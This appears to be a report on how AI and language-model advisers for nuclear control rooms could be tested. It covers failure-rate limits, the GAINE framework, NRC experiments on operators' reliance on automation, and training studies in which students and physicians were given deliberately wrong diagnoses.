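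The forecast can mislead the operator even if the language model explains it perfectly. The digital twin predicted 89.6°C for one heater, while the true value was 93.0°C. It also underestimated electrical output by 42%. If equipment runs hotter than forecast, the real safety margin is smaller than the operator thinks, so the paper is wrong to describe the low temperature forecasts as a conservative bias that improves safety margins. An error of 3.4°C hardly matters when the limit is 200°C, but it could matter close to a limit. The forecast in GPT-4o's input had no error range, so the model could not give one to the operator.

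*New Method Predicts Nuclear Power Plant Operating Parameters* (Chang and Zhao, 2026) describes NPP-GPT, a Chinese system that uses pre-trained language models to predict plant measurements. An accurate forecast would help an advisory system, but it doesn't show that the system would recommend the right response.

Zavier Ndum Ndum, one of the testbed's developers, has continued this work. In *Development and Demonstration of an AI-Assisted Digital Twin Framework for Remote Monitoring* (2025), Ndum, Lim and colleagues presented a system for monitoring and controlling small reactors remotely. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes his latest framework, AROMA-GPT, as an agent for safely supervising and controlling advanced reactors. This description gives the agent's purpose but doesn't show how often it is right. The same article covers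 RADIANT-LLM, a tool that searches NRC documents, and quotes a researcher as saying that "you just need to verify" the result. A person at a desk can do that by reading the cited document, but checking a diagnosis during a fast transient is much harder.

### What failure rates these tests support

The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, first to repeated runs of the same situation and then to the number of different situations tested.

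| Study | Test | Failure rate in the same situation | Failure rate in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two faults, ten successful runs each | Below 26% | Below 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | Three cases, no repeats reported | Below 95% | Below 63% |
| *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* | One printed answer | Below 95% | Below 95% |
| Jin and Bang | One printed dialogue | Below 95% | Below 95% |
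| Cha and colleagues | One procedure, 100 runs per set-up, with failures | Unclear, because the measure is unclear | No useful limit |

Even these limits are generous, because the rule assumes that researchers choose scenarios at random. A limit of 95% provides almost no information, because the test can't rule out a very high failure rate. It doesn't mean that the system is likely to fail.

None of the five studies compares stated confidence with accuracy or reports how well answers agreed across runs. Lee, Kim and Yu's paper comes closest to reporting repeatability. Their agent started up the simulated reactor ten times and took about 1,500 seconds each time, while a human operator's ten attempts took between about 1,500 and 1,700 seconds. The steady timing doesn't show that the agent took the same actions in every run.

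The named models in these tests range from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. Newer models might do much better, but a plant would have to test them to know.

### GAINE, a framework for choosing tests

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (July 2026), Boring, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory proposed a way to plan simulator tests of language models. They adapted an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms. GAINE divides a language model's life into four phases, with three types of question for each.

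| Phase | Verification: is it built correctly? | Validation: does it work as intended? | Benchmarking: how does it compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the data correct and correctly processed? | Do they represent real use? | Are their quality and coverage comparable? |
| Development | Are the model and its training correct? | Does the model do the task correctly? | Is it better than earlier versions and competitors? |
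| Deployment | Does the system stay within its guardrails? | Does it work for users on real tasks? | Is it better than earlier releases? |
| Monitoring | Does it still operate as intended? | Does it still work for users? | Has its performance drifted? |

Each of the 12 cells contains an automated check and a human one, for a total of 24 kinds of test. For example, software can compare the answers to different prompts, while specialists judge whether they are complete and true. Boring and colleagues recommend human checks when no objective measure of correctness exists, when a model performs badly only in certain contexts, or when an error could affect safety. A model that gives reliable advice on routine questions but is often wrong during accidents would meet all three conditions.

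Specialists can also spot errors that similar answers share, which a similarity score can't reveal. For example, the AiVA assistant's answers about Inconel left out the temperature condition.

Boring and colleagues illustrate GAINE with MIRACLE, a small language model that another Idaho project adapted to find and summarise documents in the NRC's public archive. Researchers checked how the documents were categorised, tested the model on general and nuclear questions, and compared versions of it. In one version, nuclear knowledge replaced general knowledge, and in another it was added to what the model already had. This work covered six of the 24 kinds of test, none in the monitoring phase.

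The paper's main finding was that a model can do well on automated measures and still have shortcomings when people use it. The paper gives no figures for this, and searching documents is a very different task from diagnosing a fault. The finding is still a good reason not to approve an adviser on automated scores alone.

GAINE helps engineers choose kinds of test but doesn't set pass marks. If a plant revised the coolant adviser's template, its engineers could use GAINE to choose automated requalification tests and an expert review. They would still have to decide how many scenarios to use, how many times to run each and how large a rise in the failure rate to accept. The framework can include tests of repeatability and confidence calibration but doesn't specify either. Boring and colleagues plan further guidance on specific measures.

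GAINE also allows less testing for low-risk uses and minor updates. But engineers need evidence that an update is minor, since even changing a prompt's layout can alter some answers.

### A benchmark for control-room advice

In AI research, a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with known answers that anyone can use to compare models. The Nuclear AI Wiki's complaint that no representative question set exists concerns more than nuclear knowledge. A model could answer every exam question about coolant leaks and still fail to recognise a leak from a plant's sensor readings. A benchmark for control-room advice would have to include those readings, the procedures and the time available to respond.

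Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Each run by Cha and colleagues' three-agent team took about 220 seconds and cost $0.33. At that rate, running 299 scenarios once would take about 18 hours and cost less than $100, and running each one five times would cost about $490.

Writing 299 sufficiently different scenarios is much harder. Lee, Kim and Yu selected 11 scenarios from the simulator's exercise book to train a separate diagnostic program. Engineers could produce hundreds more by varying these, but closely related scenarios provide much less evidence than independent ones. The IAEA simulator is a tool for teaching basic principles and doesn't copy a particular plant, so an operating company would also need to repeat at least some of the tests on its own full-scale simulator.

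Other researchers should be able to rerun the tests. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a study of reactor control, sets a useful example by providing its training scripts, data-generation code and validation software. A control-room benchmark could likewise publish its software and some practice scenarios while keeping the final test scenarios secret, so that suppliers couldn't train their models on them.

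## Experiments on when operators follow automated advice

An AI adviser that does well in simulator tests can still fail to make a plant safer, because operators may accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. Measuring how often they do either requires experiments with people. Two detailed experiments for the NRC used conventional automation and student participants, so their methods are more useful than their numerical results to anyone considering a language model for a plant.

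### Trust ratings and actual reliance

Much research in this field builds on a 2004 paper by Lee and See, who define trust in a machine as the attitude that it will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, summarises their three bases of trust. People may trust a system because of its past performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose its designers had in mind. An operator might trust the coolant adviser because it was right last month, because it compares redundant sensors, or because the plant bought it to catch leaks.

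Engineers often use "trust" to mean that a system performs well. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, prefers to call that trustworthiness, because a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. He calls both cases miscalibrated trust.

Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires or record whether people rely on the system, and the two methods may give different results. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, the report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues on the two NRC experiments, summarises a 2010 study by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau of a control-room display that revealed more of what the automation was doing. Operators gave the automation higher trust ratings and understood the situation better, but their overall performance didn't improve and they became worse at detecting disturbances.

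A single figure for how often people follow advice can hide large differences in behaviour. Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Operator B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

Operator A accepted every right recommendation and rejected every wrong one. Operator B accepted every wrong recommendation and rejected ten right ones, yet both operators have the same overall acceptance rate. Researchers therefore have to measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

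An operator who agrees with the adviser about a sensor fault may not have relied on it, because they might have made the same diagnosis unaided. To check, researchers can ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice and record whether the operator changes it. But this makes operators think first, which may make them more careful than they would be at work. A comparison group without the adviser avoids this problem but needs more participants.

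### The first NRC experiment: approval or silence

Watkins and colleagues ran both experiments at the University of Central Florida, on a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor. In each session, one student joined a three-person crew as a reactor operator. Researchers played the senior operator and the second reactor operator, following a script. The crew worked through a shortened emergency procedure for a total loss of AC power, and a computerised procedure tool gave the student an assessment at each step. The tool was conventional automation, and the researchers had decided beforehand which of its assessments would be wrong. They had also removed the simulator's physics so that every student would see the same events.

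The first experiment had 45 participants. Each completed 25 steps under each of two arrangements:

- Under management by consent, the student had to approve or override the automation at every step.
- Under management by exception, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time.

Management by consent is closer to advisory AI, because nothing happens without a person's decision. Under management by exception, silence counts as approval.

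Seventeen of the 25 steps were checks, such as confirming that a valve was shut. Four required the student to watch an instrument for a change, and another four required the student to operate a control. The automation was wrong on two of the checks. The researchers told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect. The students also had to watch 12 gauges throughout and tap any that fell below 20%.

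The researchers expected management by exception to reduce workload, but the students rated its time pressure higher, at 28 out of 100 compared with 19. On the same questionnaire, their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. On a separate five-point scale used during the tasks, they rated management by exception as more work, mainly because the checks and control actions felt harder. Some brain and heart measurements also indicated a higher workload, although movement and speech can affect them. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the students had to keep track of the time left to override the automation while watching the gauges.

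The students responded faster under management by exception, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 8.8. But the report gives only response times for this experiment, not how often students caught the two wrong assessments, so they may have been faster partly because they checked less. They did not respond significantly faster to the gauges.

Average trust ratings were about the same under both arrangements, in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the students trusted the automation too little, given that it was right about 90% of the time. That conclusion is weak because no score on the questionnaire corresponds to 90% reliability. A student could give a middling rating and still accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice.

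### The second experiment: what "dependence" measured

The second experiment had 31 participants and used only management by consent. It added 20 steps in which the automation proposed a rate for changing the plant's power, and the student had to reject any rate above 50 megawatts a minute. The automation was wrong on six of the 45 steps, including two of the checks and two of the power changes.

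Each student worked through the procedure twice, once with a blue box marking the exact instrument they needed and once with a larger box in which they had to find it. The larger box was meant to raise workload, but it had little effect. Ratings of mental demand rose from 24 to 31 out of 100, while overall workload stayed at about 17. Neither accuracy nor response time changed significantly.

Watkins and colleagues define automation dependence as the percentage of steps on which a participant followed the automation's recommendation. Their formulas measure something else.

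| Task | Accuracy | "Dependence" | What the dependence formula counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an instrument or control | 94% | 94% | Right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected |
| Authorising a power change | 97% | 97% | Right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected |
| Operating a control | 92% | 74% | Correct responses through the procedure tool |
| Watching an instrument for five minutes | 83% | 47% | Correct responses through the procedure tool |

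For the first two tasks, rejecting wrong advice raised a student's score for dependence on the automation, so the score measured accuracy instead. A student who approved everything would have scored 88% on the checks (15 of 17) and 90% on the power changes (18 of 20). The actual averages were higher, so the students must have rejected some of the wrong advice.

The number of mistakes gives a rough upper limit on how often students accepted wrong advice. The average student made 0.95 mistakes in 17 checks. If every mistake consisted of accepting wrong advice, students would have accepted 47% of the wrong assessments, so the actual share was at most that. By the same reasoning, they accepted at most 27% of the unsafe power changes. The wrong advice was easy to catch because the student only had to look at a valve or compare a number with 50. A wrong diagnosis from a language model could be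 much harder to spot.

The 47% for watching an instrument may simply reflect timing, because the automation gave its assessment only after the five minutes were over. A student who noticed the change earlier and tapped the instrument on the panel counted as not depending on the automation, although it had not yet given any advice. Watkins and colleagues instead treat the low figure as a sign that people under-rely on automation when they have to stay vigilant. Students depended on the automation more in this task when the blue box was vaguer (52% compared with 41%), a difference of about 0.4 of a step per student, since each version had four such steps.

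The students' trust ratings didn't correlate significantly with any of the four measures of dependence. This fits other evidence that attitudes and behaviour can diverge, but it is a poor test because two of the four really measured accuracy. The sample was also small, which gave the experiment only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation, according to the report.

Students who reported high general expectations of automation in a questionnaire before the test pressed the reset button less often when the advice was wrong because the proposed power change was unsafe. This held in both versions. They may have trusted the automation too much, but they also skipped other required button presses more often, so they may have paid less attention to the task as a whole. The result could also be due to chance, since about nine of the 180 correlations in the same table would look significant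 by chance alone.

Watkins and colleagues expected the automation's mistakes to reduce trust, especially under high workload. They found no difference in trust between the two versions and suggested that occasional failures had little effect on it. But both versions contained the same number of failures, so the experiment had no failure-free condition for comparison.

The students acknowledged only 58% of the low readings on the 12 gauges, even though they rated their workload as very low. The report suggests that highly automated work may leave people underloaded and inattentive. The experiment can't show that automation caused the misses, because nobody did the tasks without it. Still, a plant that introduces an AI adviser should measure how well crews watch everything the adviser doesn't cover.

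### How far students can stand in for operators

Students are a reasonable substitute for licensed operators in studies of simple procedural steps. The researchers reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43% to make the tasks manageable. In an earlier experiment, the NRC tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to see whether its findings from novices applied to them too. Watkins and colleagues report that workload patterns were similar but differed in some details.

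The series hasn't tested whether experienced operators trust or follow automation as students do. Operators know how a leak usually develops, so they should catch some wrong diagnoses that a student would accept. But research that Watkins and colleagues cite suggests that experienced people tend to trust and rely on well-designed automation more.

A short experiment with frequent errors could also underestimate how often operators follow wrong advice in everyday use. Each student used the automation in a single session and met a wrong assessment roughly once every eight to 12 steps. An operator might use an adviser for months between noticeable errors and gradually stop checking it.

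The scripted crew is another limitation. In a real control room, a colleague might challenge an operator who accepts a bad diagnosis, or the whole crew might accept it too. An experiment in which two of the three crew members are researchers can't show which is more likely.

### Halden's work on hidden failures

In the NRC experiments, the automation gave a wrong assessment while the instruments were right, so a student could catch the error by checking the instruments. Researchers at the Halden Project, an international programme based at IFE in Norway, study failures that are harder to detect.

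Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, presents a classification that he developed with Greg Jamieson. It has four groups:

- *Elementary failures* occur in the automation itself, as when a programming error or a loss of power produces wrong output or none.
- *Systemic failures* arise between the automation and the rest of the plant, for example when a faulty sensor feeds it bad data.
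- *Interaction breakdowns* occur between people and automation, such as a poor division of work between them.
- *Human and organisational misconceptions* include operators' false ideas about what the automation is doing.

By this classification, the NRC experiments simulated elementary failures, but the coolant case could easily involve a systemic one. If the adviser and the operator's main display both get temperature readings from the same faulty sensor, the display will seem to confirm the adviser's diagnosis. To catch the error, the crew would have to check a redundant sensor that the adviser hadn't used. An experiment that plants only elementary failures would overestimate how often crews catch systemic ones.

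Skraaning's slides describe a laboratory built for such experiments. Operators work alone on a simulator of a single small modular reactor while the automation either continues toward its goals without detecting a fault in the plant or masks the fault from the operator. The experiments are meant to test how these failures affect operators' performance and which kinds of support help. The slides contain no results.

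Nystad, Kaarstad and McDonald (2019), also cited by Watkins and colleagues, found that operators under high workload may misdiagnose strange instrument readings because they fail to consider more than one explanation. This suggests why a plausible wrong diagnosis can be hard to drop. If an adviser immediately offers "sensor fault", that could become the only explanation operators consider.

### Evidence on language-model advice

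People could respond differently to a language model's diagnoses than to the NRC's scripted assessments. The procedure tool made one claim at a time, such as that a valve was shut, while a language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a long, fluent explanation. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations of this kind made online participants more confident but no better at identifying errors.

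Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on people's trust in automation and AI. They sorted 21 under the trustworthiness of the system, nine under its performance, six under perceived risk and five under the user's skill. User skill, the factor that most separates licensed operators from the public, therefore has the least evidence. A meta-analysis they cite found that people with more expertise and a better understanding of AI tended to trust it more, which is an improvement only if they trust it when it is right.

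Studies conflict on how risk affects people's reliance on automation. In some, people in risky situations relied more on automation than on human teammates. In one, they became more accurate but took longer because they spent more time checking. In others, higher risk made people trust and use automation less. A crew facing a possible coolant leak might behave in any of these ways. According to Yamani and colleagues, nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of nuclear operation.

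The Idaho and Old Dominion team was running two kinds of experiment when it published the review in June 2025. One examines how colour-coding a language model's output affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The other compares university students with employees of the Idaho laboratory. The review reports no results from either. Laboratory employees may know far more about reactors than students, but they aren't necessarily licensed operators, so the second experiment would only partly answer the question about students.

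### Why the adviser and the crew need a joint test

Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that both too much and too little trust can lead to errors or unnecessary interventions. In a hypothetical case, the two together can cancel out the benefit of a good adviser.

Suppose operators face 1,000 diagnoses and would get 80 wrong by themselves. An adviser gets only 50 wrong. Operators follow 60% of its wrong diagnoses, which produces 30 errors. They also reject 5% of its 950 right diagnoses, and each rejection leads to an error, which adds 47.5. The total is 77.5 errors, hardly better than the operators alone and much worse than the adviser alone. In general,

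error rate = w × f + (1 − w) × r,

where w is the share of advice that is wrong, f is the share of wrong advice that operators follow, and r is the share of right advice that they reject.

An engineer who tested the adviser and the operators separately might multiply their error rates, 5% and 8%, to get a joint error rate of 0.4%. That calculation assumes that the operators check the advice independently and catch almost every error. The actual joint rate is about 19 times higher because people who have just read a diagnosis no longer judge the evidence independently.

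The benefit disappears if operators follow 65% of the wrong advice instead of 60%, because the pair then makes 80 errors, the same as the operators alone. The example also assumes that operators who reject a wrong diagnosis always find the right one. If they still follow 60% of the wrong advice but find the right diagnosis only 80% of the time after rejecting a wrong one, the pair makes four more errors, and the total of 81.5 is worse than having no adviser.

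Since the adviser alone makes only 50 errors, it may seem better to let it decide. But the operators catch 20 of those 50 errors, and these could include the most dangerous ones, such as a missed leak. The mix of situations matters too. The same totals could break down like this:

| Situation | Diagnoses | Adviser wrong | Errors by operators alone | Errors by operators with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
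| Routine | 900 | 20 | 65 | 56 |
| Abnormal | 100 | 30 | 15 | 21.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 77.5 |

Here the adviser reduces errors overall but raises them by more than 40% in abnormal events, when the plant can least afford them.

A test of crews working with an adviser needs enough wrong advice to measure how they respond to it. If crews in an experiment follow 30 of 50 wrong diagnoses, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 72%. In the example, that range corresponds to between 71 and 84 errors, which is too wide to show whether the adviser helps. Detecting a difference as small as 77.5 errors against 80 would take about 180,000 independent diagnoses in each group. A plant should therefore look for an adviser that reduces errors by much more, and use deliberately wrong advice to find out where crews fail to catch the adviser's mistakes.

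Bye raises the "wild idea" of giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them active. By the formula, if deliberate errors doubled the number of wrong diagnoses to 100, operators could follow at most about a third of them without raising the total above 77.5. The idea seems much safer to try in a simulator than in a working plant.

### What human reliability analysis would need

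Analysts who estimate the probability of operator error for a plant's risk assessment would need at least four figures for each important type of event:

- how often the adviser is wrong;
- how often crews follow it when it is wrong;
- how often they reject it when it is right; and
- how often they reach the right diagnosis after rejecting its advice.

They would also need to know how long crews take.

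Bye asks whether analysts can assess the AI separately or have to treat the human and the AI as one system. He thinks existing methods may still work if they start from the human, because the operator's role matters more than the technology inside the adviser. That is plausible for the structure of the analysis, since an operator misled by an adviser resembles one misled by a faulty display. But analysts would still have to observe the operators and the adviser together to count their combined errors, because the 77.5 errors in the example can't be derived from the adviser's 50 and the operators' 80 alone.

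Watkins and colleagues suggest that analysts treat dependence on automation as a factor that changes the probability of error and varies by task. This is a good idea, but their dependence figures aren't suitable for it because they don't separate right advice from wrong. The students' separate counts of accepted and rejected advice would be a better starting point.

Other data cover only part of what analysts need. Using data from analogue and digital control rooms, the NRC has published figures on how often people fail to correct an error when they check their own work or a colleague's. Checking an AI adviser may be harder, since an operator can question a colleague and judge how sure they are. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (SSM, 2026), a report from the Swedish nuclear regulator, notes a lack of reliable data to support the expectation that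 more automation will allow smaller crews at these reactors.

Any figures a plant collects will apply to one version of the adviser. Suppose a new version is as accurate as the old one but writes more persuasive explanations, and crews now follow 80% of its wrong diagnoses. In the example, total errors would rise from 77.5 to 87.5, and a test of the software alone would show no change. Requalification should therefore include crews when an update affects how the adviser presents its answers.

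## Experiments on training operators to judge automated advice

Training can probably make operators less likely to follow wrong advice, as long as they practise with the kind of wrong advice they will get at work. The best evidence comes from experiments in which students ran a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. These experiments did not include licensed operators or language models. They also did not show whether people who learn to catch wrong advice start rejecting more correct advice.

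### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several of these experiments on AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the system that controls the air in a spacecraft cabin. Its five subsystems run by themselves until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the cause and recommends a repair. Before accepting the diagnosis, participants can check tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each of these appears only when clicked and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can tell from the clicks what each person checked.

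In this task, as in the coolant question at shift turnover, the person receives a diagnosis and can compare it with separate readings. Participants also had to record a value every minute and click an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier training experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with 24 participants. One group was only told that the aid might fail, while the other also met wrong diagnoses during practice. In a later test, the second group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

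The second group made extra checks only after the aid had indicated a fault. Otherwise, it monitored the system no more closely than the first group. Operators with similar training might carefully check a diagnosis of "sensor fault" but miss a temperature rise that the aid had not flagged.

### Practice with missed faults

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of practice on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they practised with the aid on ten faults, after being warned that it could fail and told to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid gave no alarm on two of the ten. The experimenter told students after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had caught.

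The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid was right about the first nine, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Students who practised with missed faults | Students who only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Didn't notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

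The groups were small (18% is probably two of 11 students, and 80% eight of ten), but the first difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed fault, the other students had nearly caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the first group had learned from training, though a plant would prefer its operators to have that experience in a simulator.

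Practice with missed faults did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. In all, 17 of the 23 students followed it, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 90%. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the error looked at 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who later followed the wrong diagnosis. The students apparently judged the aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, and losing trust in the alarms did not affect their trust in the diagnoses.

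A later experiment with 45 participants produced the same separation after a longer gap. Participants trained for three and a half hours with a fully reliable aid, an aid that misdiagnosed faults, or an aid that failed to detect them. A week later, all three groups worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Participants who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

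In another process-control experiment, people got used to an aid that was always right, and then the researchers either removed it or had it give a wrong answer. Without the aid, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. The wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more. A plant that trained its crews only for the loss of the aid, which is the easiest failure to stage in a simulator, would leave them unprepared for wrong advice.

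### How long one bad experience lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured the effect of a single wrong diagnosis by an automated aid on 88 engineering students. All had learned to find faults by hand and passed a test of that skill. They knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the researchers told them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 right diagnoses before a final wrong one.

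| Right diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier wrong diagnosis | Followed it, after one earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference between the totals is statistically significant, but it comes almost entirely from the shorter sessions. After 20 right diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. This result involves too few people to show that the protection fades, but it is also little evidence that the protection lasts. An operator might get hundreds of right answers between two wrong ones.

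The results for the students' checking are more encouraging. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted the full two hours. They didn't take significantly longer to decide. Their trust ratings fell after the failure and slowly recovered, so anyone relying on a questionnaire would have thought the lesson was wearing off, although the students' behaviour had hardly changed.

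Reichenbach and colleagues also stopped the simulation straight after the final diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong advice, six hadn't looked at all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

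Training could teach operators to perform the steps of a check without thinking about what they see. A log would show that an operator opened the redundant coolant sensors, but not whether the operator took in the numbers. An instructor could ask trainees to report the reading and what it implies, for example "TC-3 is four degrees above both redundant sensors, so it has probably drifted".

A far smaller share of students followed wrong advice in this experiment than in the earlier one, where 74% did. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who could already diagnose faults without help. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this requirement made the difference, but it is a reason to teach operators to diagnose faults without the adviser before they start using it.

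### Physicians with a language model

Trained professionals can also follow wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half the physicians.

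Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a 14-point difference after statistical adjustment. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

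The AI's errors still misled some physicians after 20 hours of general training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group. It also had no group that worked without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, calls the comparison group "unassisted", but those physicians could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The 14-point difference may therefore come partly from physicians being misled by errors and partly from others losing the help of a good recommendation. A similar trial with operators would need a third group that gets no advice to separate these effects.

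KAUST also mentions a separate trial in which AI training raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. The two results are compatible, since a course could teach people to make better use of good advice but still leave them vulnerable to bad advice, so an average gain in accuracy is weak evidence that operators will catch an adviser's mistakes.

Medical researchers have started to study the problem more directly. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial in which Teng and colleagues simulated exposure to plausible language-model errors to test how susceptible 111 medical students were to them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, with 72 AI-trained physicians, that tested a nudge, a small prompt meant to make people scrutinise doubtful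 advice. A nudge has to appear whenever someone uses the system, so a plant could add one to its adviser's screen but couldn't count it as a skill that crews have learned.

### What carries over to a control room

The AutoCAMS experiments resemble control-room work more closely than the physician trial does, though the trial's technology and participants are a closer match. Together they make it likely that operators need practice with wrong diagnoses, because many people still followed them after warnings or general courses. The percentages probably won't carry over to control rooms, because licensed operators know their plant much better than the students knew AutoCAMS, and the AutoCAMS aid didn't add the long explanations that a language model can.

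Participants in the AutoCAMS experiments worked alone, and the physicians judged written cases, which don't get worse while someone thinks about them. A control room crew can share the work of checking advice but may have little time to do it during a transient. Only an experiment with whole crews could show which difference matters more.

### Where practice would fit in nuclear training

Nuclear plants already have most of what such training needs. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, US applicants for an operator's licence complete the plant's training programme, then take a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they follow a requalification programme in cycles of no more than 24 months. They have to pass a comprehensive written examination and, every year, another operating test. The NRC can require operators who fall short to complete more training before they return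 to licensed duties. (This requalification is of people, as distinct from the tests that engineers repeat after changing the adviser's software.)

Crews do much of the practical work in a simulator that copies their plant's control room. Instructors insert faults such as coolant leaks and failed instruments, and the crew responds using the plant's procedures.

Practice with an automated adviser could start in initial training, once trainees can diagnose common faults without it. Every requalification cycle could then include scenarios in which the adviser is right, wrong, silent or unavailable. Instructors could first collect results from ordinary training sessions. The annual operating test would be a poor place to start, because operators could lose their licensed duties over a measure that nobody has yet validated.

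AI is also entering these simulators as a training aid. Nuclearn, which makes AI software for the nuclear industry, and GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators, have announced a joint project, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* of 6 October 2026. GSE will add tools that let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language. The tools will also summarise a crew's performance, adapt quizzes to each trainee and explain the plant's physics during a session. Separately, Nuclearn plans to use simulator data in its own products, including decision support for operators.

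These tools could save instructors time, and faster scenario writing would help a programme that needs many cases. But the announcement gives no evidence that they make operators better at judging advice, and the tools for instructors aren't designed to do so. If one model supports both the training and the adviser, trainees could also learn the adviser's mistakes, such as a wrong explanation of how a slow leak appears on the instruments. Instructors should take the right answer from the fault they inserted and have a specialist check the explanations.

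### A programme built from the findings

The table sets out a possible programme, using the coolant question as the example, with the evidence for each part from the experiments above.

| Exercise | What the crew does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Records its own diagnosis and the reading that supports it, then opens the adviser's answer | Tried with medical students, without a group that saw the advice first |
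| Plausible wrong diagnoses | Deals with a real temperature rise that the adviser blames on a sensor | Tested with a simpler aid: more checking and, in one experiment, fewer people misled |
| Missed faults | Deals with a slow rise that the adviser doesn't mention | Tested with a simpler aid: more people noticed the first missed fault |
| Several runs of one question | Compares ten answers to the same question | Untested as training |
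| Immediate feedback | Learns the inserted fault as soon as it has decided | Included in some experiments, but not tested separately |
| Repetition after a model change | Practises on cases where the new version answers differently | Untested |

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes the closest test of having people judge a case before they see automated advice. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy rose. This shows that people can benefit from advice after committing to an answer, though some students might have improved just by thinking about the case twice. It doesn't show that judging first protects people from wrong advice. The exercise would still be useful to control-room instructors, because it reveals whether the advice changed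 a crew's diagnosis.

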